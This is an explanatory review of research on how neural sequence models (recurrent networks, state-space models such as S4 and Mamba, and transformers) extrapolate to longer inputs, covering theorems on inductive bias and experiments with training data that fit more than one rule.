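Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define a quantity for how much the data leave open, adapted from earlier work on regression. Take a class of models and consider every pair p, q in it that makes identical predictions on all the training inputs. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the most that any such pair can disagree on an input x′ within δ of the training data:

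U(δ) = max TV( p(· | x′), q(· | x′) )

TV is the total variation distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the models never give the same output. The distance between inputs can be measured as the number of positions at which they differ, after padding them to the same length. The string 11101 is then at distance 1 from the training string 1110. The two parity rules give opposite answers for it, so for any class that contains both, U(1) has its maximum value of 1.

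Low extrapolation uncertainty does not imply accuracy. If the first-four rule were the only rule in the class that fitted the 30 strings, U would be 0 at every distance, but the model would still get half of all longer strings wrong when the true rule was parity. Cen and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by altering the input at random before every prediction, both in training and in use. If this step replaces each token with probability β, U(δ) is at most 2(1 − β)δ, whatever the underlying models are. Since U never exceeds 1, the bound is informative at distance 1 only if β is above one half. Replacing even one bit with a coin toss makes parity unpredictable. Ordinary text is less sensitive to small alterations. With a few synonyms inserted at random, their language models beat models trained with five other methods in nearly every comparison.

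The definition also ignores the optimiser. It counts every model that fits the data, including those that training would never reach.

### What short sequences leave open

The clearest proofs about training concern linear recurrent networks, which have the same form as a single S4 layer. At every step the same matrix A updates the hidden state, B feeds in the input (a single number) and C computes the output. If the hidden state has d numbers and starts at zero, the output after k inputs is

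yₖ = CB xₖ + CAB xₖ₋₁ + CA²B xₖ₋₂ + … + CAᵏ⁻¹B x₁

The numbers CB, CAB, CA²B and so on are the network's impulse response, the outputs that follow a single input of 1. They determine everything the network computes. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, considered training on sequences of length k where the correct output is just the last input times a constant w. With unlimited data and independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the loss (half the average squared error) is

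½(CB − w)² + ½(CAB)² + … + ½(CAᵏ⁻¹B)²

A linear state-space model's outputs on sequences of length k depend only on the first k terms of its impulse response, so collecting more sequences of that length gives no information about CAᵏB or any later term.

Take k = 2, w = 1 and three hidden units. Let B = (1, 0, 0), so inputs enter the first unit. Let A shift each unit's content to the next unit and discard the content of the third. Let C = (1, 0, c). The impulse response is then 1, 0, c, 0, 0, … On two inputs the network outputs x₂, which is correct for every value of c. On three inputs it outputs x₃ + c x₁. This is correct if c = 0, but if c = 100, the inputs 1, 0, 0 produce 100 instead of 0.

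Any network with three hidden units that reaches zero loss on sequences of length four also extrapolates to longer ones. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the cube of a 3×3 matrix is a weighted sum of its square, the matrix itself and the identity. Each term of the impulse response after the third is then a fixed weighted sum of the three terms before it, so if CAB, CA²B and CA³B are all zero, all later terms are too. In general, every solution with zero loss extrapolates if the training length k is greater than the number of hidden units d. Training on length three is not enough here. If A sends the third unit's content back to the first and C = (1, 0, 0), the impulse response is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … This network is right on every sequence of three inputs but wrong on sequences of four.

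### Why gradient descent can still extrapolate

Networks often have more hidden units than their training sequences have steps. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, can still find a solution that extrapolates. If training reaches zero loss, the network is correct at every length, provided that the matrix A starts out symmetric (unchanged when its rows and columns swap places), B and C start out with the same entries, w is positive and k is at least 3.

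The proof first shows that B and C stay equal during training, because they play the same role in the loss and gradient descent changes them in the same way. A stays symmetric for a similar reason. With k at least 3, zero loss requires CA²B = 0. Because A is symmetric and C has the same entries as B, CA²B is the sum of the squares of the entries of AB, which is zero only if AB = 0. Every term from CAB onward is then zero. A itself doesn't have to be zero, and in their experiments it usually stayed far from zero.

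The theorem does not cover the example with k = 2, where symmetry does not guarantee extrapolation because two opposite contributions can cancel. If A multiplies one hidden unit by 1 and another by −1, and every entry of B and C is 1/√2, the impulse response is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … This network is symmetric and has zero loss on sequences of two, but it fails on sequences of three.

Near-zero training loss does not guarantee correct extrapolation either. A symmetric network can have an extra unit that contributes 0.001 to the first output and doubles its content at every step. On training sequences of length three, it adds errors of only 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 to the impulse response, but 20 steps after the first output the error exceeds 1,000.

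Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also tried ordinary starting weights, without the symmetry. They trained linear networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 30 hidden units on sequences of length 5, and all three remained accurate up to length 15. When they added wrong targets for the later steps, the same architectures fit length 5 but failed beyond it. So all three could represent solutions that fail on longer sequences, but training on length 5 alone did not lead to them.

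### A preference for few effective hidden units

Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* that gradient descent tends to find solutions with few effective hidden units, which can have very long memories. Earlier work on infinitely wide networks had suggested a bias toward short memory. That bias could also explain the theorem above, because the correct rule there uses only the latest input.

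They generated the correct outputs with a small linear network, the teacher, that has m hidden units, and trained a larger one, the student. Both have a symmetric A and equal entries in B and C. One can then choose coordinates in which A is diagonal, with entries a₁, …, a_d, and the impulse response becomes

CAʲB = b₁² a₁ʲ + b₂² a₂ʲ + … + b_d² a_dʲ

The squares bᵢ² are never negative, so if they add up to 1, they are probabilities. The terms of the response are then the averages of 1, a, a², a³ and so on, where a is a random number that equals aᵢ with probability bᵢ².

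Suppose the teacher has a single unit that keeps 90% of its content at each step, so its response is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, … A student with 40 units that matches the first three terms has an average a of 0.9 and an average a² of 0.81. The variance is 0.81 − 0.9² = 0, so all the probability is on 0.9 and the student matches the teacher at every later step. Matching only two terms would fix only the average. A student with half its probability on 0.8 and half on 1 also starts 1, 0.9, but its response levels off at 0.5 while the teacher's decays to 0.

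By a theorem from statistics, the averages of a, a², …, a²ᵐ determine the distribution of any random number a that takes at most m values. If the teacher has m units, a student that reaches zero loss therefore extrapolates when k is greater than 2m, however many units the student has. In experiments with a five-unit teacher and a 40-unit student, the extrapolation error fell once k passed 10, as predicted. GRUs had a similar threshold, but at about four times the teacher's number of units, which the theory doesn't explain.

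Small random starting weights lead to B and C being nearly equal, so assuming that they are equal is less artificial than it looks. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that early in training the difference between the two shrinks exponentially while their sum grows at the same rate. The guarantee holds with probability at least 3/4, for more than 20 hidden units and in the limit of very small starting weights. The other idealisations are harder to remove: a linear update, unlimited data, infinitely small learning steps and a loss that converges to zero.

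### Correct examples that spoil extrapolation

Adding a correctly labeled example to a finite training set can make extrapolation worse. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* for a linear state-space layer with a diagonal A and every entry of B and C fixed at 1. If A has diagonal entries a₁, …, a_d, the impulse response of the trained layer, or student, is d, the sum of the aᵢ, the sum of the aᵢ², and so on. The paper uses a teacher whose response is d, 1, 1, 1, … The student matches it at every length if one aᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0.

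Suppose the only training example is a sequence of length 7 that consists of a 1 followed by six zeros. The correct output is 1, so zero loss requires

a₁⁶ + a₂⁶ + … + a_d⁶ = 1

Many combinations satisfy this equation, but gradient descent moves each entry at a speed proportional to its fifth power. If all the entries start near zero and one is twice as large as another, the larger one moves 32 times as fast. For suitable starting weights, the largest entry reaches 1 while the others barely move, and this is the solution that extrapolates.

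If we add a second sequence with its single 1 in sixth place, the correct output is again 1, which requires a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = 1. This example pushes all the entries upwards at the same rate, whatever their size, so the largest no longer grows faster than the others. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, from some starting points, training on the first sequence alone produces a solution that extrapolates, while training on both sequences produces one that fits them perfectly but fails on longer sequences. With eight hidden units, for example, two entries near 0.89 and six near −0.13 satisfy both equations. After 20 steps, that network's response is about 0.2, while the teacher's is still 1.

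The extra example can only shrink the set of solutions that fit the training data, and it does not exclude the right one. It does harm by changing the path gradient descent takes. A measure such as extrapolation uncertainty, which depends only on the set of solutions, can't measure this effect.

The theorem is narrow. It starts from a single training example and may hold for only a very small set of starting weights. Those weights are near zero, whereas practitioners start modern state-space models from weights designed to preserve memory. The experiments are broader. In one, Slutzky and colleagues trained all the matrices on many sequences. Adding sequences with large final entries raised the error from 0.19 to 16.6, on a scale where always outputting zero scores 1. They also trained an S4 network to classify 45,000 small photographs, fed in as sequences of pixels. Adding 500 correctly labelled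 images with invisible noise cut its accuracy on ten chosen test images from 70% to 10%. They designed the noise to cause errors on those images, so the result is stronger evidence that the network is vulnerable to attack than of how ordinary data affect it.

### How large inputs affect Mamba's memory

Mamba's input-dependent forgetting gives it a bias that S4 does not have. In *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, Yu and Erichson (2025) analysed this bias for a single selective layer. They measured each input's share of influence, which is how strongly the final output responds to a small change in that input, divided by the total for all inputs. In an S4-style layer, these shares are the same for every sequence.

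In Mamba's layer the step size is Δₜ = ln(1 + exp(w·uₜ + b)), where uₜ is the current token's vector and w and b are learned. Yu and Erichson multiplied one token's vector by a growing number c. If w·uₜ is positive, Δₜ grows in proportion to c, and the fraction of the old state that remains, exp(AΔₜ), shrinks exponentially. With A = −1, a step size of 10 leaves about 0.005%. The influence of every earlier token therefore falls faster than any inverse power of c. If w·uₜ is negative, Δₜ shrinks towards zero and the large token hardly enters the state. This happens for almost every setting of the weights, so the bias comes from the architecture and is present before training.

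Such a bias suits language, where a few words carry most of the meaning. It suits an image read pixel by pixel less well, because there is little reason for one colour to erase everything before it. Yu and Erichson illustrated the problem with a task in which a network must recall the size of the first input after a long run of zeros and one random final input. Mamba's layer failed when the first input was small and the last one large, while the S4-style layer handled every combination.

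Their remedy splits each token's vector into blocks, each with its own w, and adds a term that does not depend on the input. A large token is then likely to erase the memory of some blocks but not others. With eight blocks and random starting weights, the chance that all of them react in the same direction is 1 in 128. They describe the resulting bias as milder, with the influence of earlier tokens falling like 1/c², but their theorem gives this only as an upper bound, which does not rule out a faster fall. The modified model outperformed S4 on a set of long-sequence benchmarks on which Mamba does badly. It needed a lower learning rate for the weights that set Δₜ, because these become harder to train as sequences get longer.

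The analysis covers one layer in the limit of infinitely large inputs. Real Mamba models rescale their inputs between layers, which keeps c moderate, and many compute Δₜ with a more complicated formula.

### The RASP-L conjecture for transformers

For transformers, there is no comparable account of the path training takes. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes the rule of thumb that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data, with length measured in a language suited to transformers.

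Their language, RASP-L, is a restricted form of RASP, which other researchers had designed to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a program either applies a function to every position separately or, like an attention layer, selects earlier positions by a yes-or-no test and combines their values. Programs have no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also limits values to small integers, and a program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one but may not do other arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to extrapolate to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, a simple RASP-L program can solve it too, and the training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails elsewhere.

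Copying a string illustrates the conjecture. If no token occurs twice, a short program can copy the string by finding its last output token in the original and writing the token that follows. Transformers trained on such strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string has only two different letters, this lookup is ambiguous, and the program would have to calculate exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow. Transformers trained on these strings failed on longer ones. The diversity condition mattered when models had to count from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers handled sequences of 100 almost perfectly, but models whose training sequences all had the same length did not extrapolate at all.

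Parity has no simple RASP-L program, since computing it needs either a loop or an exact count that can be arbitrarily large. Trained transformers were no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. But when the model outputs the running parity after each bit, every prediction needs only the previous parity and the next bit. Most models trained this way on strings longer than 35 bits were perfectly accurate on 50-bit strings.

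Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a description of results and do not claim that trained weights resemble the compiled program. The conjecture is also hard to apply in practice, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may exist without being easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically.

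### From conjecture to theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced RASP-L with a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can test which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that pass a test, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". For example, a program can check whether ones outnumber zeros by counting both and comparing the totals. Programs in their extended version can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

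C-RASP can express only one of the engineer's two rules. A program can compute "parity of the first four bits" by counting to identify the first four positions, then reading their bits and combining them. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute "parity of all the bits", even in the extended version of the language, because comparing counts does not reveal whether a count is odd.

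They also replaced training with an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner takes all transformers that give the right output on every string of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on the part of attention between distant positions that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the theorem guarantees that for every n above some N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n tokens, twice the maximum length it had to fit.

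The proof works by elimination. When a program exists, the complexity scores stay below a fixed limit as n grows, and only finitely many different algorithms score below that limit. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some length. Once n/2 exceeds the largest of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training differs from this learner in several ways. At n = 100 the learner must fit more than 10¹⁵ bit strings exactly. It finds the simplest solution by definition, whereas gradient descent may not. Standard training does not penalize distant attention, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary starting weights keep this penalty small. The theorem covers transformers with learned position vectors or none, and it does not give the value of N₀.

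Despite these idealisations, the theory predicted real training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from 17 regular languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers extrapolated on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program but not on the four that lack one. However, the researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens, so the successes show that transformers can extrapolate on these languages with suitable settings, but not that a typical run would.

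One of the four failures was on a simple version of the Flip-Flop task, which two Mamba-style layers can represent at every length. All the tasks tested are in TC⁰, so circuit complexity does not explain why transformers have difficulty with Flip-Flop.

### How long the training strings must be

Researchers have since tried to determine the missing value of N₀. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds on the training length sufficient for transformers with one or two layers to extrapolate. In its proofs, a transformer extrapolates when shorter training sequences can "simulate" its internal behavior on longer ones.

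According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for all of C-RASP. For a fragment of C-RASP that corresponds to finite precision, bounds exist but grow exponentially with program size, and no smaller ones are possible. If the bound were 2ˢ for a program of size s, a program of size 20 would need training strings of about a million tokens. The paper also proves a much lower, polynomial bound on the strings' compressed length.

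*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree at every length. This is the counterpart of the result that linear recurrent networks always extrapolate when k is greater than d. Once the data reach that length, they determine the rule, so extrapolation uncertainty is zero and inductive bias no longer matters. With shorter strings, extrapolation depends on which of the remaining rules training selects, and these bounds do not describe that selection. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) leaves out gradient descent because its dynamics are "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), which covers guarantees for vocabularies that grow with the input, also relies on an idealised learner.

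### Rules that depend on every bit

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, came closer to real training by studying how the loss changes around a solution. Their explanation uses average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For the parity of the first four bits, it is 4 for strings of four or more bits. For the majority rule, which checks whether a string has more ones than zeros, it grows like √n and is about 8 for strings of 100 bits.

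When one bit flips, the output of an attention layer that averages over n tokens changes by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that small change enough to reverse the answer. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread, so a tiny spread greatly magnifies small differences. But a slight change to the weights will usually alter the spread and remove most of the magnification.

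Hahn and Rofin made this precise for a transformer T whose answers are 1 and −1. Let θ be its weights, Δ a small random change to them and S(n) the average sensitivity. In the limit of long strings, and then of ever smaller changes, the average over strings and changes satisfies

average of (T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))² ≥ S(n)/n − ε

where ε shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, S(n)/n is 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. So however small the change to the weights, a transformer that computes parity perfectly will be about as bad as one that ignores its input, if the strings are long enough. For the first-four rule, S(n)/n is 4/n and goes to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such fragility.

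A transformer that has learned parity on short strings would therefore extrapolate to all lengths only if it matched an exact solution perfectly. The theorem also suggests that training will prefer rules with low sensitivity, because gradient descent tends to settle where small changes to the weights have little effect, and highly sensitive rules have no such places on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the functions that generated the data. A transformer that writes down the running parity avoids the difficulty, because each step then depends on only two bits.

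The theorem holds only in the limit of long strings, for transformers that output a single answer and have no causal mask. It describes the region around a solution and does not cover how training reaches it. Low sensitivity is also not enough for a transformer to extrapolate. In the Flip-Flop task, changing a letter affects the answer only if the letter is near the latest written value, which in a random string is usually close to the end. The average sensitivity therefore stays small at every length, yet Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on longer strings.

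## Experiments with training data that fit more than one rule

The proofs about training rely on idealised learners or on limits such as infinitely long strings, but an experiment can use an ordinary network and training procedure. The researcher picks two rules, trains a network on data that both rules explain, tests it on inputs where they disagree, and records which rule its outputs match. For example, if the first bit of every training string equals the string's parity, then "copy the first bit" and "compute the parity" both explain the data. The string 1100 separates them because its first bit is 1 and its parity is 0.

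The design comes from a debate in linguistics. Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear fit more than one grammar, yet all children settle on the same one, so they must have an innate preference for it. Likewise, if nothing in a network's training data favours a rule but most training runs follow it anyway, the preference comes from the learner. The network must also do well on new examples like those in training, because otherwise it may have learned neither rule.

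### Learning from a single example

In an early study, *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) compared LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks (which combine each token with its neighbours in a small window) using training sets as small as one example. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds. In one task, the only training example was a string of a's, and the correct output was an equally long string of b's. A network could learn to count (output as many b's as there are a's) or to memorise (always output the same number of b's). The test inputs were up to ten tokens shorter or longer than the training input.

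Their first measure is the share of runs that agree fully with a rule on every test input. All 100 LSTMs without attention learned to count when the training string had 40 a's, but none did when it had 10. Transformers and convolutional networks memorised in more than 90% of runs at every length. In a second task, the single training example paired a string of a's with twice as many b's. Trained on 10 a's and 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten, while 94% learned to double when trained on 20 a's and 40 b's. So even for a fixed architecture, the preferred rule depended on the length of the training example.

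The share of runs treats a network with one wrong output like a network with only wrong outputs. The second measure, description length, gives partial credit. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of the trained network. The sender transmits the outputs that rule C gives on the test inputs, one at a time, in a code based on the network's predictions. An output to which the network assigns probability p costs −ln p units, called nats. After each output, both sides retrain their copies with that example included. The total cost is

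L(C) = −ln p₁(y₁ | x₁) − ln p₂(y₂ | x₂) − … − ln pₖ(yₖ | xₖ)

where yᵢ is the rule's output on test input xᵢ, and pᵢ is the prediction of the network trained on the original data and the first i − 1 test examples. An output that the network predicts with certainty costs nothing, and one with probability 1/2 costs 0.69 nats. The rule with the smaller total is the one the network favours.

Description length can reveal a preference for a rule even when few runs follow it perfectly. With a training string of 20 a's, only 7% of the LSTMs without attention counted perfectly, but their description length was 2.5 nats for counting and 55.7 for memorising. In another task, the training strings had one symbol in the middle and four identical symbols on each side, such as aaaabaaaa. The network could learn to output either the middle symbol or the fifth. On strings of other lengths, all the convolutional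 networks chose the fifth, whereas 69% of the transformers chose the middle. Only 5% of the LSTMs without attention chose the middle every time, but their description length for that rule was half that for the other.

Because of the retraining, description length also depends on how fast a network adapts to a rule after seeing more examples of it, and that speed is irrelevant if the network will get no more examples. Both measures also cover only the rules on the researcher's list. In a fourth task, networks learned to translate 40 symbols and saw the word "thrice" with only six of them. When "thrice" came before one of the other symbols, no network of any architecture consistently repeated the translation three times or consistently ignored the word. Description length still favoured ignoring it by a wide margin.

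### Inductive bias in bits

A different measure expresses how much inductive bias a task requires. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, start from a hypothesis space, a broad set of possible models, and draw a model h at random from those that fit the training data. The required bias is

I(ε) = −log₂ Pr(test error of h ≤ ε)

Suppose the training data are the engineer's 30 strings of one to four bits. All 2³² ways of labelling the five-bit strings fit these data. If the hypothesis space consists of all these labellings, each equally probable, a perfect score on five-bit strings requires 32 bits of inductive bias, because only one labelling matches "parity of all the bits". If the space consists of only that rule and "parity of the first four bits", each equally probable, a perfect score requires 1 bit. An amount of inductive bias in bits is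 therefore meaningless unless the hypothesis space is specified.

The models in the space can also come from ordinary training runs with different seeds. I(0) is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of runs that succeed fully. By this measure, the middle-symbol rule requires about 0.5 bits beyond what Kharitonov and Chaabouni's transformers already provide, and 4.3 bits beyond what their LSTMs without attention provide.

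Boopathy and colleagues estimated much larger amounts of inductive bias. Recognising handwritten digits required 2,568 bits in a very broad space of smooth functions, but only 38 in a space of trained nine-layer networks. They concluded that choosing a neural network at all provides most of the bias. A probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶⁸ is too small to measure by sampling, so they fitted a curve to the test errors of sampled models and estimated the probability from its far tail. Their bound on the estimation error assumes that the curve is accurate in that tail.

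To calculate how many bits an architecture provides, they substitute its test error for ε. Two architectures with the same error get the same number of bits even if they fail on different inputs, so the measure can't be used to determine which of two rules a learner prefers. They applied it to images, to learning new written characters from single examples and to balancing a pendulum, but not to sequence models. The definition does allow a test set of longer strings, though.

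### Which verb to move

The best-studied case of ambiguous training data is how English forms questions. The statement "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" contains two auxiliary verbs, "don't" and "do". English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front and ask "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" This is the hierarchical rule, because it depends on how phrases nest. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In simpler sentences, the two rules give the same question.

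McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks to produce questions that fit both rules and to copy statements, some of which had a clause in the middle. They then tested whether the networks began new questions with the main auxiliary. Without attention, the median GRU did so 1% of the time. With a form of attention that selects positions without using their content, it did so 78% of the time, and with attention that uses content, 17%. For Elman networks, the same two forms of attention gave 43% and 64%, so the effect of attention depended on the recurrent unit. LSTMs stayed at 5% or below.

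Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from a squashing function that keeps the entries of a GRU's state between −1 and 1. An LSTM's memory cell has no such limit and can count positions, which may make the linear rule easier to learn. When McCoy and colleagues added squashing to the LSTM's cell, the model's median rose from 5% to 43%. Removing squashing from the GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%.

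The preference for hierarchy did not carry over to a second task, in which networks changed verbs from past to present, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims". The verb has to agree with the subject, "zebra", but agreeing with the nearest noun worked equally well in the training data. Every ordinary recurrent network that learned the task followed the nearest noun almost without exception. Only a tree-structured network, which received the correct grammatical analysis of each sentence and combined words in that order, followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks (99% and 94%). Ordinary GRUs learned the hierarchical rule for questions as well as the tree-structured network did when the training data favoured that rule, so the networks differed in their preference for the rule rather than their ability to learn it.

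Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs, by contrast, tended to follow the hierarchical rule. The researchers attribute the difference from McCoy and colleagues' results to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They used a dropout rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1. At low rates, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's networks also favoured the linear rule.

### How later work revised the result for transformers

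Two studies in 2021 and 2022 found that transformers also follow the linear rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this depended on when training stopped. The earlier studies stopped once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improved, while Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps. Their models averaged 80% accuracy over ten seeds on the sentences that distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one, in tasks where the earlier studies had reported less than 20%. Among models with two to ten layers, those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, and the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did.

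Training length was only part of the explanation. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the studies had also used different training objectives. The earlier studies had trained models to predict only the output, here the question, while Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which predict every token, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, and only language modelling gave high accuracy on the deciding sentences in all five. A GRU trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, whereas one trained to predict only the output did not. So some behaviour that had seemed to be a property of recurrent networks came from the training objective.

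Their explanation is that the two rules are equally good for choosing the auxiliary but not for predicting the whole text. A grammar with nested phrases can describe all the sentences more simply than one that works from left to right. For a simplified agreement task, they calculated which kind of grammar gave the better combination of simplicity and fit, and the result matched the rule that transformers learned. The evidence is a correlation over a few datasets, but if the explanation is right, training data that are ambiguous about the question a researcher asks can still favour one rule through their other content.

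A network can also contain both the hierarchical rule and the linear one. Partway through training, one of Ahuja and colleagues' transformers chose the main auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires, in 30% of the sentences where the two rules give different answers. The researchers removed some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, and the smaller network that remained chose the main auxiliary in 100% of them. Removing a different set of heads left a network that chose it in 0% but was still perfect on sentences like those in training. The researchers could find both smaller networks for most of training. When they added 10,000 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training data, they could no longer find the network that followed the linear rule.

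### When the seed decides

Networks with the same architecture and training set can learn different rules if their random seeds differ. McCoy and colleagues found that Elman networks with content-based attention chose the main auxiliary anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time, when the seed changed only the initial weights and the order of the examples.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this variation with 50 seeds per training set. They kept the ambiguous questions and changed the statements that the transformer had to copy. In some statements, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". No run learned the hierarchical rule when none of the statements had such a clause, but most runs did when all of them had one. Accuracy on familiar sentences was 100% in every case, so it could not show which rule a run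 had learned.

With a mixture of statement types, some runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this by saving the model every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in its accuracy on the deciding sentences:

TV = (1/T) × (|Acc₁ − Acc₀| + |Acc₂ − Acc₁| + … + |Acc_T − Acc_T₋₁|)

Runs with a low TV ended near 100% or near 0%, which means they applied one rule throughout. When a tenth of the statements favoured the linear rule and the rest favoured the hierarchical one, some stable runs ended near 100% and others near 0%.

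An average hides this split. Suppose that three quarters of runs always follow the hierarchical rule and one quarter always follow the linear rule. The average accuracy is 75%, but no single run behaves that way, and two runs picked at random follow the same rule only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Someone who knows the architecture and the training data can then predict how often each rule will appear across runs, but not what the next run will do. (Agreement across refits can itself serve as a measure.)

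How much a given architecture's results vary between seeds can depend on the training data. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures in the copied statements, using only statements that favour the hierarchical rule. With fewer than five structures, runs were stable but memorised the structures they had seen. With between five and twenty, many runs were unstable. With fifty or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

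These thresholds were measured in an artificial language with 72 word types, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks. In natural text, nobody controls how many sentences favour each rule or how varied those sentences are. We therefore can't infer from these experiments whether a real corpus falls in the stable or the unstable range.

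### How often the output changes

All these experiments require a short list of candidate rules. Such a list can be impossible to write for long sequences, because the number of possible output patterns grows exponentially with length. *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ishii, Ueda and Miyao, 2023) avoids the list by measuring how often a network's output changes as it processes a sequence.

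They generated 500 datasets, each from a random string of 100 a's and b's. Every prefix of the string (its first token, its first two tokens and so on) received a label of 0 or 1, and the label changed between one and five times along the string. The network trained only on the two prefixes on either side of each change, so it saw at most ten labels. It could have recovered all the others by keeping each label until the next change. Ishii and colleagues then read the network's outputs on all the prefixes as a signal f[0], …, f[N−1] and split it into waves with a Fourier transform:

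F[k] = Σ f[n] exp(−2πi kn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

The size of F[k] measures the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the string. The dominant frequency is that of the strongest wave. For a string of 100 tokens, k = 5 means one cycle every 20 tokens, while k = 50 means the output alternates at every token.

With ten seeds per dataset, the outputs of LSTMs and GRUs had lower dominant frequencies than those of Elman networks in all four combinations of depth and width. Adding layers to an LSTM made its outputs change even more slowly. None of the three architectures usually learned the simple solution of keeping each label until the next change. On most datasets, the median loss on the remaining prefixes was higher than it would be for a network that always gives both labels a probability of one half. In one example, networks trained with labels only at lengths 60, 61,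 84 and 85 produced periodic outputs along the whole string.

Differences in expressive capacity don't explain this result. Ishii and colleagues cite earlier proofs that GRUs and Elman networks have the same capacity and that LSTMs have more, yet the GRUs behaved like the LSTMs. Two networks with the same dominant frequency can still disagree on half the prefixes, so the measure describes the style of a network's extrapolation but doesn't predict particular outputs.

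### When a prompt breaks one of two rules

Ambiguity can also arise when the training data fit two rules at once. For example, the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb all have equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. A model trained only on such strings is never trained on an example that follows just one of the rules. The prompt bbaab already breaks the order rule, but the model can still make the numbers equal by adding one a. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this rule extrapolation and test it on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules, with five seeds per architecture.

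The table gives the average percentage of completions that obeyed one rule after the prompt had broken the other. The chance column is for a model that picks every token at random.

| Training strings | Rule that can survive | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
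| n a's, then n b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 30 | 66 |
| Correctly nested and [ ] | Nesting of [ ] | 13 | 54 | 64 | 98 |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| Paired and [ ], nesting optional | Pairing of [ ] | 13 | 100 | 68 | 98 |

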